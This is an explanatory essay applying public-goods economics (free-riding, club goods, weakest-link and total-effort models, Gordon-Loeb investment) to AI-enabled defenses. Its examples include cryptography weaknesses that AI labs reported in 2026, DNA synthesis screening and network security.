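# Which AI-enabled defenses are private, club or public goods

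## What makes a defense a private, club or public good?

An AI-enabled defense is a protective measure in which artificial intelligence does a substantial part of the detecting, fixing or designing. Examples include a model that searches a company's code for security flaws, a system that picks out an unfamiliar virus in wastewater, and a program that proposes the structure of a new vaccine. The people who benefit from these defenses are often not the people who pay for them. Economists sort goods into four types according to who can benefit and whether one person's benefit reduces another's. A good's type largely determines whether anyone will buy it, how much they will buy and who will go without.

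Whether a defense is a private, club or public good depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if people who do not pay can be kept from the benefit at reasonable cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives examples of both. A grain of rice is rival because Sally cannot eat it once Bob has, but a Bruckner symphony is not, because Bob's enjoyment takes nothing from Sally's. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it, but a streetlight is not, because Bob cannot stop his neighbour from walking in its light even if Bob paid for it. Paul Samuelson brought rivalry into the modern theory in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959.

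| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an hour of a security analyst's time; a dose of vaccine | Club good: a members-only feed of information about attackers; an outbreak forecast for paying subscribers |
| Not excludable | Common-pool resource: the attention of a volunteer who maintains open-source software; the power of an antibiotic to kill bacteria | Public good: a published software patch; a public outbreak warning |

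Common-pool goods are the least intuitive category. One example is the time of an open-source maintainer, who reviews changes to a project and releases new versions. Anyone in the world can send in a bug report, and each report leaves less time for the others. An antibiotic pill is a private good, but the drug's effectiveness is a common-pool good, because every course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance and no seller can stop others from using up the effectiveness that remains.

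"At reasonable cost" matters in the definition because exclusion is almost always possible if someone spends enough on it. Cars count as excludable because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. A good's type can also change over time. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let stations shut out non-payers. Some economists think legal rules do more than technology to determine a good's type. Whether a good is public doesn't depend on who supplies it. A private company supplies a public good when it publishes a free patch, while a toll road is excludable even if a government runs it.

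### Free-riding and Samuelson's condition

Suppose three companies rely on the same flawed piece of software. A fix would be worth $4,000 to the first company, $3,000 to the second and $2,000 to the third, and it would cost $6,000 to make. Once someone publishes it, all three can install it. No company will buy the fix alone, because even the first would spend $6,000 to gain $4,000. Yet the fix is worth $9,000 to the three of them together, so making it would leave them $3,000 better off in total. If they split the cost in proportion to what the fix is worth to each, they would pay about $2,667, $2,000 and $1,333, and each would gain more than it paid.

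Some companies can gain by understating what the fix is worth to them. If the third company claims it is worth nothing, the other two still value it at 7 between them, enough to cover the cost, and the third benefits without paying. The second company can reason the same way, since the first and third companies' values add up to 6, exactly the cost. If both do this, the only value reported is the first company's 4, which is less than the cost, so nobody gets the fix.

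This is free-riding, which means benefiting from a defense that others pay for. In *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea of club goods, Marciano (2021) quotes Samuelson's account of the motive, which is that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much a shared good is worth to them. One user with a large enough stake can solve the problem by funding the defense alone. A company that valued the fix at 7 would pay the full cost of 6, and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some states could play this role in AI safety.

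Most defenses can be bought in different amounts, so a yes-or-no test is not enough. Suppose the three companies can buy rounds of AI review for their shared software at 6 a round, and each round is worth 1 less to each company than the round before. The first round is worth 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 in total, the second 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the third 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The second round is worth exactly what it costs and the third is worth less, so the companies should stop at two. This is an example of Samuelson's condition, which says that a public good should be provided until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost.

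$$MB_1(q) + MB_2(q) + \dots + MB_n(q) = MC(q)$$

Here $q$ is the amount of the good, $MB_i(q)$ is what one more unit is worth to user $i$, and $MC(q)$ is what that unit costs. Adding up the benefits makes sense only because the same unit serves everybody. With a private good, each buyer compares their own benefit with the price, and different buyers buy different amounts. A defense is underprovided when its supply is below the amount that would maximise total benefit minus cost. If each of the three companies bought only for itself, none would pay for any rounds of review, although two rounds would maximise total benefit minus cost.

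Samuelson's condition defines the right amount of a public good but gives a government little help in reaching it. A government could reach that amount by billing each user according to their marginal benefit, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it cannot observe those benefits. If it asks, people who expect their answers to determine their tax bills have a reason to understate how much they benefit.

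Free-riding is related to a broader concept, the spillover (or externality), which is a benefit or harm to people who took no part in a decision. Every public good creates spillovers, but many spillovers come from goods that are not public. For example, a beekeeper sells honey, a private good, and the bees also pollinate the neighbour's orchard.

An organisation that secures its own network also helps protect other people's. Attackers steer malicious software through several networks to cover their tracks, as Hansel (2013) describes in *Cyber Security Governance and the Theory of Public Goods*, so each secured network gives them one less route to their targets. Weak protection in one place likewise exposes others. In 2000 a student in the Philippines created the "I love you" virus, which caused several billion dollars in losses worldwide. Investigators identified the student but could not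 prosecute, because Philippine law did not yet prohibit creating malicious software. The damage fell mainly on the rich economies of America, Western Europe and East Asia, so the people who would have gained most from a better Philippine law had no say in it and paid nothing toward it.

### Buchanan's clubs, and what the fence costs

An obvious answer to free-riding is to admit only those who pay. The American economist James Buchanan developed the theory of such arrangements in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which aimed to cover the goods between purely private and purely public ones. One of its examples is the swimming pool, which rich families own and poorer communities share. A purely private good is best used by one person or family, while a pool is best shared by more. Each new member lowers everybody's share of the bill but adds to the crowd, so a club should keep admitting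 people until the saving from one more member only just makes up for the extra crowding.

Take a team of specialists whom several companies keep on call in case of a cyberattack. The team costs 100 a year, and each member company adds 1 to every member's expected cost of waiting for help. With $n$ members, each one bears

$$\frac{100}{n} + n$$

which is lowest at ten members, where it comes to 20. With five members it is 25, because the bill is too heavy, and with twenty it is 25 again, because the queue is too long.

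Members don't have to queue for a feed of threat intelligence (information about attackers, their tools and the traces they leave), as they do for the on-call team. The second term therefore drops out, each member's share of the cost keeps falling as the club grows, and the best club includes everybody. Excluding people from the team protects its members from crowding, but the only economic purpose of excluding people from the feed is to make them pay.

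Exclusion also does damage, as the example of the three companies shows. Suppose a vendor spends 6 to make the fix and sells it behind a login at a single price. At a price of 3, the first two companies buy and the vendor takes in 6. At a price of 2, all three buy and the vendor still takes in 6, so it has no reason to prefer the price that serves everyone. If the fix is worth only 1.5 to the third company instead of 2, serving all three means charging 1.5 and taking in 4.5, which does not cover the cost. The vendor therefore charges 3, and the third company stays exposed even though sending it the fix would cost nothing.

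The fix then yields a net benefit of 1, against 2.5 if everyone had it and zero if nobody had made it. This is the usual trade-off with a non-rival good. Excluding people who don't pay can get the good made, but it also denies the good to people whom the supplier could have served at no extra cost. Charging each member a different price would reduce this waste. Marciano shows that Buchanan wanted this, with shares that reflect what each member would willingly pay. Vendors do not know those amounts any better than governments do, although exclusion makes lying riskier, because a company that pretends not to care gets no fix.

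### Classifying the parts

Real defenses seldom fit in one cell of the table. In a 1968 chapter, Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan called the orthodox definition of a pure public good "highly restrictive". Hansel concludes that cybersecurity does not meet it, since a state that invests in cyber defense protects its own networks first and everyone else's only to a degree. The word "cybersecurity" covers goods of every type, so arguing over whether it is a public good is fruitless. It is better to classify each part of a defense separately.

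Vaccination provides three goods that are fairly easy to tell apart. A dose is a private good. Any number of factories could use the formula at once, so it is a club good while a patent or trade secret protects it and a public good afterwards. The fall in transmission that follows a vaccination campaign is also a public good, and it reaches people who never took a dose. Someone might pay for a dose, and a company might invest in the formula if it expects a patent, but no individual has much reason to pay for the fall in transmission.

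Similarly, in network defense, an hour of an analyst's time is a private good. The detection rule the analyst writes in that hour is non-rival, and the employer can sell it, share it with a few partners or publish it. The lower risk to other people's networks is a spillover that nobody charges for.

### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure electrical grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government.

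The companies did not name any algorithms. They wrote that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. These standards are newer algorithms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

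The discovery involves three goods, each of a different type. One is knowledge of the flaw. Among defenders this knowledge is non-rival, since briefing one company leaves no less to tell the next. It is also excludable, at least for now. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes an early reaction from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who confirmed that the company had been briefed and could not share all the details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out. The knowledge is therefore a club good, with secrecy as a condition of membership.

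This restriction is easier to justify than the vendor's login, because the people it excludes include attackers who could use the same knowledge. It may not last, though. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Another group could publish its own discovery at any time, which would make the knowledge available to everyone, including attackers.

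The replacement standard is a public good because anyone can read it and build software to it, and one bank's use of an algorithm takes nothing from another's. AI found the problem in this case, but the fix already existed. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies backed the US government's call for organisations to adopt the NIST algorithms as soon as possible. They did not need to pay for new algorithms to be designed first.

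Each organisation's own switch to quantum-resistant encryption is mostly a private good. When an engineer spends a week replacing the encryption in one bank's payment system, other systems still need their own replacements, and the bank keeps most of the benefit. Some of the cost may be in hardware, as *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The switch also has spillovers, because an organisation that delays exposes the customers and partners who write to it. According to the agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could decrypt once they have the means.

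The companies' plans fit the classification, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to benefit from switching from the old algorithms and are doing so. This is fairly weak evidence about anyone else, because both companies are large and know precisely what is wrong with those algorithms. Most of the organisations that need to make the same change know only that the algorithms have some flaw.

### Three reasons for too little defense

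Too little defense can result from free-riding, inability to pay or underestimated risk, but only free-riding is a public-good problem. When a small hospital puts off the switch, free-riding is mostly not the reason, because nobody else's switch will protect its records. The hospital may lack the money, or its managers may think the danger is remote, which is an easy mistake to make while the details remain secret.

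Free-riding, lack of money and misjudgment can each keep a hospital from buying a worthwhile defense, but they need different remedies. Suppose a defense costs 6, would save the hospital 8, and benefits no one else. If the hospital has only 5 and no one will lend to it, a grant or a loan would solve the problem. If its managers estimate the saving at only 3, they need better evidence. Free-riding requires a way either to make the beneficiaries pay together or to exclude those who don't pay. A quick way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the buyer is the only one who benefits, because free-riding would then disappear while the other two problems would remain.

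Hansel applies a similar distinction to states and judges that genuine free-riding poses only a modest risk to international cooperation on cybersecurity. Poor countries have less to lose from attacks, so they have less reason to invest. Hansel cites American officials who believed that some governments did not care about cybersecurity, lacked the technical capacity to run an emergency response team, or both. The essay dates from 2013 and relies on officials' impressions, so it can't be used to measure how much each cause contributes. Hansel matches remedies to the causes, proposing technical and legal aid for states that lack the means and international penalties for states that neglect their networks.

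In practice the causes overlap. Reliable evidence about a risk is itself non-rival, and once released it reaches people who never paid for it, so a manager may misjudge a risk because this public good is undersupplied. Poverty also distorts Samuelson's sum, which adds up what users would pay. A clinic with no budget adds almost nothing to the sum, however many patients the defense would protect. A defense that matters mainly to poor users can therefore fail the test even if nobody free-rides, though there may still be good reasons to provide it.

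## How large is the shortfall when people can free-ride?

Because of free-riding, the three companies in the last section bought no AI review of their shared software, although two rounds would have been worth paying for. In a bigger group, the shortfall can be far larger or almost disappear, depending on how the members' efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount everyone gets may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems that many people maintain.

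Varian illustrates the three rules with a walled city. Under total effort, the builders all work on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their labour. Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. Under best shot, there are several walls, and only the highest matters. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives network examples of the same rules. For total effort, the speed of a peer-to-peer download depends on what the machines sharing the file contribute in total. For weakest link, one weak password can let an attacker into a whole organisation. For best shot, two well-connected points on the internet's backbone can communicate as long as one route between them survives.

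### The model

In Varian's model, firm $i$ gains $v_i$ if the shared system holds and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort. If it puts in $x_i$ units, its expected payoff is

$$P(F)\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

where $P(F)$ is the probability that the system holds and $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. More effort always helps, but each unit helps less than the one before.

Suppose 100 firms rely on the same system, with $v = 10$ and $c = 1$ for each firm, in millions of dollars. Let $P(F) = 1 - e^{-F}$. The risk of failure is then $e^{-F}$, so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

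### When efforts add up

A little more effort lowers the risk at the rate $e^{-F}$, which is worth $v_i e^{-F}$ to firm $i$. The firm keeps paying while that exceeds $c_i$, and stops when

$$e^{-F} = \frac{c_i}{v_i}$$

For each of the 100 firms, the right-hand side is 1/10, so no firm will pay to lower the risk that the system fails below 10%. Samuelson's condition uses the combined benefit to all 100 firms, which is 1,000, so the group as a whole would want to lower the risk to 1/1,000, or 0.1%, a hundredth of what it is under free-riding.

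The shortfall in effort is surprisingly small. Reducing the risk to 10% takes 2.3 units of effort, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9. By free-riding, the firms together save $4.6 million on effort but add $99 million to their expected losses.

The gap widens as the group grows. The optimal risk would be 1% with ten firms and 0.01% with a thousand, but the voluntary risk is 10% in every case because each firm still considers only its own 10 million.

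If the firms differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for all of the defense and the others free-ride. Suppose one firm has 100 million at stake instead of 10 million. It will pay until the risk is 1%, and the other 99 will contribute nothing, because they would stop paying once the risk fell to 10%. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if it has a member willing to pay alone. Large technology companies that fund open-source code are in roughly this position. But "privileged" only means that somebody supplies some of the good. With the large firm included, the optimal risk for the group is about 0.09%, so the actual risk of 1% is still eleven times the optimum.

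The firm that does the work may also be the wrong one. If the large firm's effort costs 2 million a unit, its ratio of benefit to cost is still 50, against 10 for the others. It therefore does everything, although any of the others could do the same work for half the price. (In practice it might simply hire one of them.)

Varian also considers the case where one firm can commit before the others. Suppose one firm has 20 million at stake and each of the others has 10 million. If all the firms choose at once, the large firm reduces the risk to 5% by itself and ends up 16 million ahead after paying for the effort. If it can commit first to doing nothing, the others have to step in, but they reduce the risk only to 10%, and the large firm ends up 18 million ahead. When security depends on the firms' total effort, letting them move in turn can make the system less safe but never safer.

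Best shot gives the same figures as total effort in the 100-firm example. Only one firm's effort counts, and that firm stops when the risk is 10%, although the group would want it to continue to 0.1%. For example, several firms might each write a patch for the same flaw, and everyone then installs the best one. The other patches are wasted work, which is why Hirshleifer concluded that it is generally efficient for only the cheapest producers to contribute. Firms that can't see each other's plans may pay for the same patch twice, or all wait for somebody else to write it.

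A fine could close the gap in theory. Under Varian's proposal, the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply would pay for everyone else's losses whenever the system fails. In the example, that firm would then act as though it had 1,000 million at stake and reduce the risk to 0.1%. But a firm with 10 million at stake probably can't pay a fine of 990 million.

### What cheaper effort changes

If AI cuts the cost of effort by a factor of ten, to $c = 0.1$, the voluntary risk falls from 10% to 1% and the optimal risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. The voluntary risk is still a hundred times the optimal risk, because the ratio equals the number of firms regardless of the cost of effort.

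The financial improvement is large, though. Expected losses plus spending on effort total about $102 million when effort is expensive and firms free-ride. Perfect cooperation would reduce that to $8 million. Cheap AI without cooperation reduces it almost as much, to $10.5 million, assuming AI doesn't also make attacks cheaper.

The constant ratio comes from the choice of $P$, and other reasonable choices give different answers. Suppose there is a 1% risk that no effort can remove, perhaps because some flaws are impossible to find. The voluntary risk is then 11% and the optimal risk 1.1%, a tenfold gap. When effort becomes ten times cheaper, the risks fall to 2% and 1.01%, and the gap is only about twofold. Nobody knows the true shape of $P$ for real software, so the example shows how the incentives work but can't be used to predict the size of the shortfall in any particular system.

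### When the weakest firm decides

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so nobody gains from building higher than the lowest of the others. In the 100-firm example, each firm matches the lowest effort in the group, but only up to 2.3 units. It would rather stop there, where the risk has fallen to 10%, even if every other firm did more.

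For identical firms, a 10% risk is also the optimum. Lowering the risk further would need another unit from every firm, at a total cost of 100 per unit instead of 1, which exceeds the benefit. There is no shortfall because a firm can't free-ride when doing less reduces its own protection along with everyone else's.

This is still a bad system to depend on. At the optimum, the 100 firms spend 230 million dollars on effort and expect to lose another 100 million. That total of 330 million compares with about 8 million when efforts add up. Redesigning the system so that one member's failure does not bring down the others may be worth more than any amount of cooperation within it.

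The firms could also settle on something worse than 10%. If every firm expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is its best choice too. The same is true of any common level of effort between zero and 2.3. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook version with two players. Contributing costs a player 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. Both then gain 1, but a player who contributes alone loses 1, so each is willing to contribute if confident that the other will.

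Seeing what others have done helps a great deal. Varian shows that firms moving in turn reach the best of these outcomes, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) support this. Subjects who chose in sequence behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while those who chose simultaneously made only partial progress toward the ideal. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that players can also overcome a lack of trust if each makes a binding promise to match the lowest contribution.

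Trust doesn't help if one member has a good reason to do little. Suppose effort costs one of the 100 firms 5 million a unit instead of 1 million, perhaps because it runs old equipment or has no security staff. That firm stops adding effort when the risk falls to 5/10, or 50%, and every other firm stops there too. The optimal risk is 10.4%, because an extra unit from everyone now costs 104 million and is worth 1,000 million times the remaining risk.

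The best use of money is therefore to help the laggard. AI tools that make effort cheaper for the other 99 firms leave the risk at 50%, as does any extra spending by those firms. To reach the optimum, the laggard would have to spend another 7.9 million dollars on effort and would gain only 4 million from the lower risk. The other firms together would gain about 237 million after paying for their own extra effort. If each of them gave the laggard 40,000 dollars on condition that it made the extra effort, everyone would be better off.

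The alternative is to require firms to do the work. Varian shows that a standard of due care achieves this in a weakest-link system, where making firms pay for any failure they cause is not enough. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, and a firm that falls short pays for the others' losses. The standard also removes the trust problem, because every firm knows what to expect of the rest. But it leaves the laggard almost 4 million worse off than before, and a small firm might close instead of complying.

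If firms' costs vary at random, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm with unusually high costs. It makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is also more likely to include a firm with unusually low costs.

Brooks objects that true weakest links are rarer than the theory suggests, because an islander on Anarchia who distrusts the neighbour can build a dyke around their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, a cautious owner who encloses their half builds a dyke as long as three sides of the island, and the neighbour needs only two more. Together they build five sides where four would have been enough, but the cautious owner stays dry whatever the neighbour does. A company that isolates its network from a careless supplier's makes the same choice.

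### What the model assumes

The model assumes that attackers' behavior is fixed, but real attackers move on from a well-protected firm to an easier target. According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), this can lead firms to spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about the threats they see.

Firms in the model also know each other's costs and benefits. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg drop that assumption for the weakest-link case and find that even the best outcome is inefficient. The favorable result for identical firms probably depends on the firms knowing they are identical.

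The model also assumes that each firm chooses only once. Firms in a real industry deal with each other for years, so they can agree to share the cost and stop paying if one drops out. In the total-effort example, an equal share of the optimal effort would cost each firm only about 69,000 dollars. The threat to stop paying works only if firms can see who has paid, and carrying it out hurts everyone, but a small, stable group could well do better than the model predicts.

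Grossklags and colleagues, however, note that firms can keep backups as well as protect the shared system. Backups reduce a firm's own losses but do nothing for anyone else. A firm with good backups loses less if the shared defense fails, so it has less reason to contribute to that defense.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but a malicious customer could use it to make a dangerous virus. Screening means checking what a customer has ordered and who the customer is before shipping.

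The supplier pays for these checks, and strangers get nearly all of the benefit. Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA manufacturer, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP) think tank, adds that suppliers see little risk to themselves, partly because there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. In the model's terms, the supplier's own $v$ is close to zero. A firm whose $v$ is below its $c$ makes no effort, and in a pure weakest-link system its inaction would cancel the effort of every other firm.

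Mandatory screening appears to benefit society by much more than it costs. IFP cites an estimate that it would return £3.50 for every £1 spent in the UK, although any such figure depends on a guess about how often someone would try to cause a pandemic.

AI is making the checks much cheaper. Software that compares orders with lists of dangerous sequences is already free, so most of the cost is in verifying customers. IFP reports a study in which AI-assisted verification cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, AI cuts the cost of verification from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. That will persuade some suppliers to screen, but a supplier that sees no benefit in screening still saves $1.18 per customer by skipping verification.

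Estimates of current screening coverage are much lower when measured by suppliers than by orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites experts who think that only 20% of orders go unscreened. These estimates could both be right, since major suppliers commonly screen while smaller ones are inconsistent, and some suppliers may screen without announcing it. The number of suppliers matters more for a weakest-link defense, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

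Zakaria and colleagues call this a "classic free-rider problem", but they also find that suppliers often fail to screen because of cost or a lack of clear rules in their country, not because they oppose screening. These suppliers resemble the laggard in the 100-firm example, and free tools and simple checklists would help them more than penalties.

IFP thinks the weakest-link reading is too pessimistic. If malicious customers can't tell which suppliers screen, any order risks an investigation, which will deter some of them. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. In IFP's simulation, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieved almost nothing, but the benefits grew quickly above 50–60%. IFP aims for 80% coverage.

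This is plausible, and it makes the problem look more manageable, since the last few holdouts would no longer decide the outcome. But it depends heavily on how easily screening deters people, which nobody has been able to measure. It also removes a way of paying for screening. A public list of suppliers that screen would let careful customers reward them, but it would also identify the suppliers that don't. The argument comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds this work. Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio have since acknowledged, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that advances in AI and biotechnology could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

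Governments have begun to replace voluntary screening with rules. The table draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) and Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Must buy only from certified suppliers, which screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests | Issued November 5, 2026; full force in October 2027 |
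| United States, all buyers | Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend mandatory screening to the whole market | Pending |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary since 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill would make screening mandatory | Stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification |

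The new American policy works much like Varian's standard of due care. NIST will set the standard and test suppliers against it, whereas the 2024 rules let suppliers attest to their own compliance. A laboratory that breaks the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also affects foreign suppliers, because they want American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool under the earlier rules so that its customers could qualify for American grants.

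But the policy covers only buyers with federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy gives suppliers that sell only to private customers no new reason to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the entire American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, since the United States makes 30–40% of purchases and many foreign suppliers would comply to sell there. They also warn that a badly designed rule could entrench large suppliers, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

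Several suppliers want Congress to pass such a law. Gammack and others in the industry signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for one. Screening would still cost these companies money, but they would no longer lose orders to competitors that skip it.

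## Will firms pay to secure their own networks?

Network security is the closest to a private good of all the AI-enabled defenses, because a company would bear most of the cost of a break-in to its own network, such as lost sales, ransom payments and repairs. Buyers therefore have more reason to pay for it than for any of the other defenses. DNA suppliers, by contrast, pay for screening that mostly protects strangers.

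An AI model can read a firm's own code, find vulnerabilities and propose fixes. Monitoring software on a large network raises more alerts than people can investigate, and a model can help by gathering the relevant records for each alert and ranking the likely attacks first. During an attack, an AI agent can cut an infected machine off from the network or suspend a stolen account while an analyst is still reading the alert.

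Everything a firm buys to secure its own network is excludable, and most of it, such as analysts' time and computing power, is rival. Software is non-rival, since copies cost almost nothing, but vendors ration it by licensing it for a fixed number of users or machines. A fix for code that only one firm runs is of little use to other defenders, so the firm loses nothing by keeping it private. Any firm with the money can buy these tools, except for the strongest models, which developers sometimes reserve for selected users.

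### How much protection is worth buying

Even a firm that keeps the whole benefit shouldn't spend as much as it expects to lose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled the choice. A breach would cost the firm $L$, and without further spending the probability of a breach is $v$. If the firm spends $z$, the probability falls to $S(z,v)$, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's net gain is

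$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

and it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of $S$, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spend is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. A firm that faces a 50% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $5 million, so it should spend at most $1.84 million.

The number is easiest to derive from the curve in the last section, where each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, notes that this curve has the same ceiling. Write it as $S = v e^{-kz}$, where $k$ measures how much each million dollars achieves. The best spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then

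$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{\ln x}{x}, \qquad x = kvL$$

for any $x$ above 1, and zero below that. The share peaks at $1/e$ when $x = e$. If security tools are poor, they aren't worth buying, and if they are excellent, the firm doesn't need to buy much. For the firm with $5 million of expected losses:

| Share of remaining risk that $1 million removes | Best spend | Remaining chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
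|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $0 | 50% | $5.0 million |
| 42% | $1.84 million | 18% | $3.7 million |
| 63% | $1.61 million | 10% | $2.6 million |
| 99.6% | $0.61 million | 1.8% | $0.8 million |

Better AI tools move a firm down the table. A firm that spent nothing on security can find it worthwhile to start. A firm that already spends a lot can cut its budget and still be safer, so a falling security budget is weak evidence of neglect.

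Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every curve that fits their assumptions, and Willemson showed that it doesn't. The counterexamples involve threats that a firm can eliminate by spending enough. Suppose eliminating the risk in the example takes $5 million, and the remaining risk is proportional to the square of the amount still unspent. The best spend is then $2.5 million, or 50% of the expected loss. If the risk falls in almost a straight line, each dollar is nearly as useful as the last, and the best spend can approach 100% of the expected loss. Mathematicians later proved the 37% rule for a wide range of other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016). Nobody knows which curve describes a real firm, so I'd treat 37% as a rough check on a budget.

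The model also leaves out fixed costs and extreme risks that matter for small and public organisations. It assumes that the firm already has some security staff, so that new measures carry no fixed cost. It excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, where a buyer would reasonably pay extra to avoid ruin.

A very vulnerable system isn't always the best one to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where $400,000 is at stake, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it each dollar doesn't reduce the risk enough to be worth spending. If AI doubled what each dollar achieves, the range would widen to roughly 4% to 87%, so some old systems that firms had sensibly given up on would become worth defending.

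The calculation so far counts only the firm's own losses. Gordon and colleagues later added the harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data the attackers steal. Suppose that harm is another $10 million, and each $1 million of spending removes 63% of the remaining risk. The firm still spends only $1.61 million, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. Spending $2.3 million, which leaves a 5% chance, would be best for the firm and outsiders together. On this curve, the ratio of the actual risk to the best level equals the ratio of the total harm to the firm's own harm. That ratio is 2 here, compared with 100 for the shared system in the last section. If outsiders bore only a tenth of the total harm, the risk would be just 11% too high, and it would be roughly right to call the defense a private good.

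### Contagion between networks

A firm's security also depends on the firms it connects to. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) starts with airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags and still load a bomb that another airline missed. It then applies the same model to computer networks, where an intruder who gets into one machine can often reach the rest.

In their two-party example, if the amounts are read as thousands of dollars, each firm would lose $1 million in a breach. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach and a 10% chance of a breach spreading from an unprotected neighbour. Protection costs $185,000 and stops only direct attacks.

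If its neighbour is protected, a firm that spends $185,000 on protection saves $200,000 in expected losses, so protection is worth buying. If its neighbour is unprotected, an intruder might get in through the neighbour anyway, and a second breach does no further damage. Protection then saves the firm only $180,000, so the firm won't buy it. So either both firms buy protection, or neither does and each expects to lose $280,000.

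Neither firm is free-riding at that price, because each would buy if it trusted the other to do the same. At a price of $250,000, both would free-ride. Each would prefer not to buy, whatever the other did, even though each would be $30,000 better off if both bought than if neither did.

The problem gets worse in a large network. If nobody else is protected, the most a firm would pay for protection falls from $180,000 with one neighbour to about $77,000 with nine and about $1,100 with 49. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive disappears as the number of unprotected machines grows without limit.

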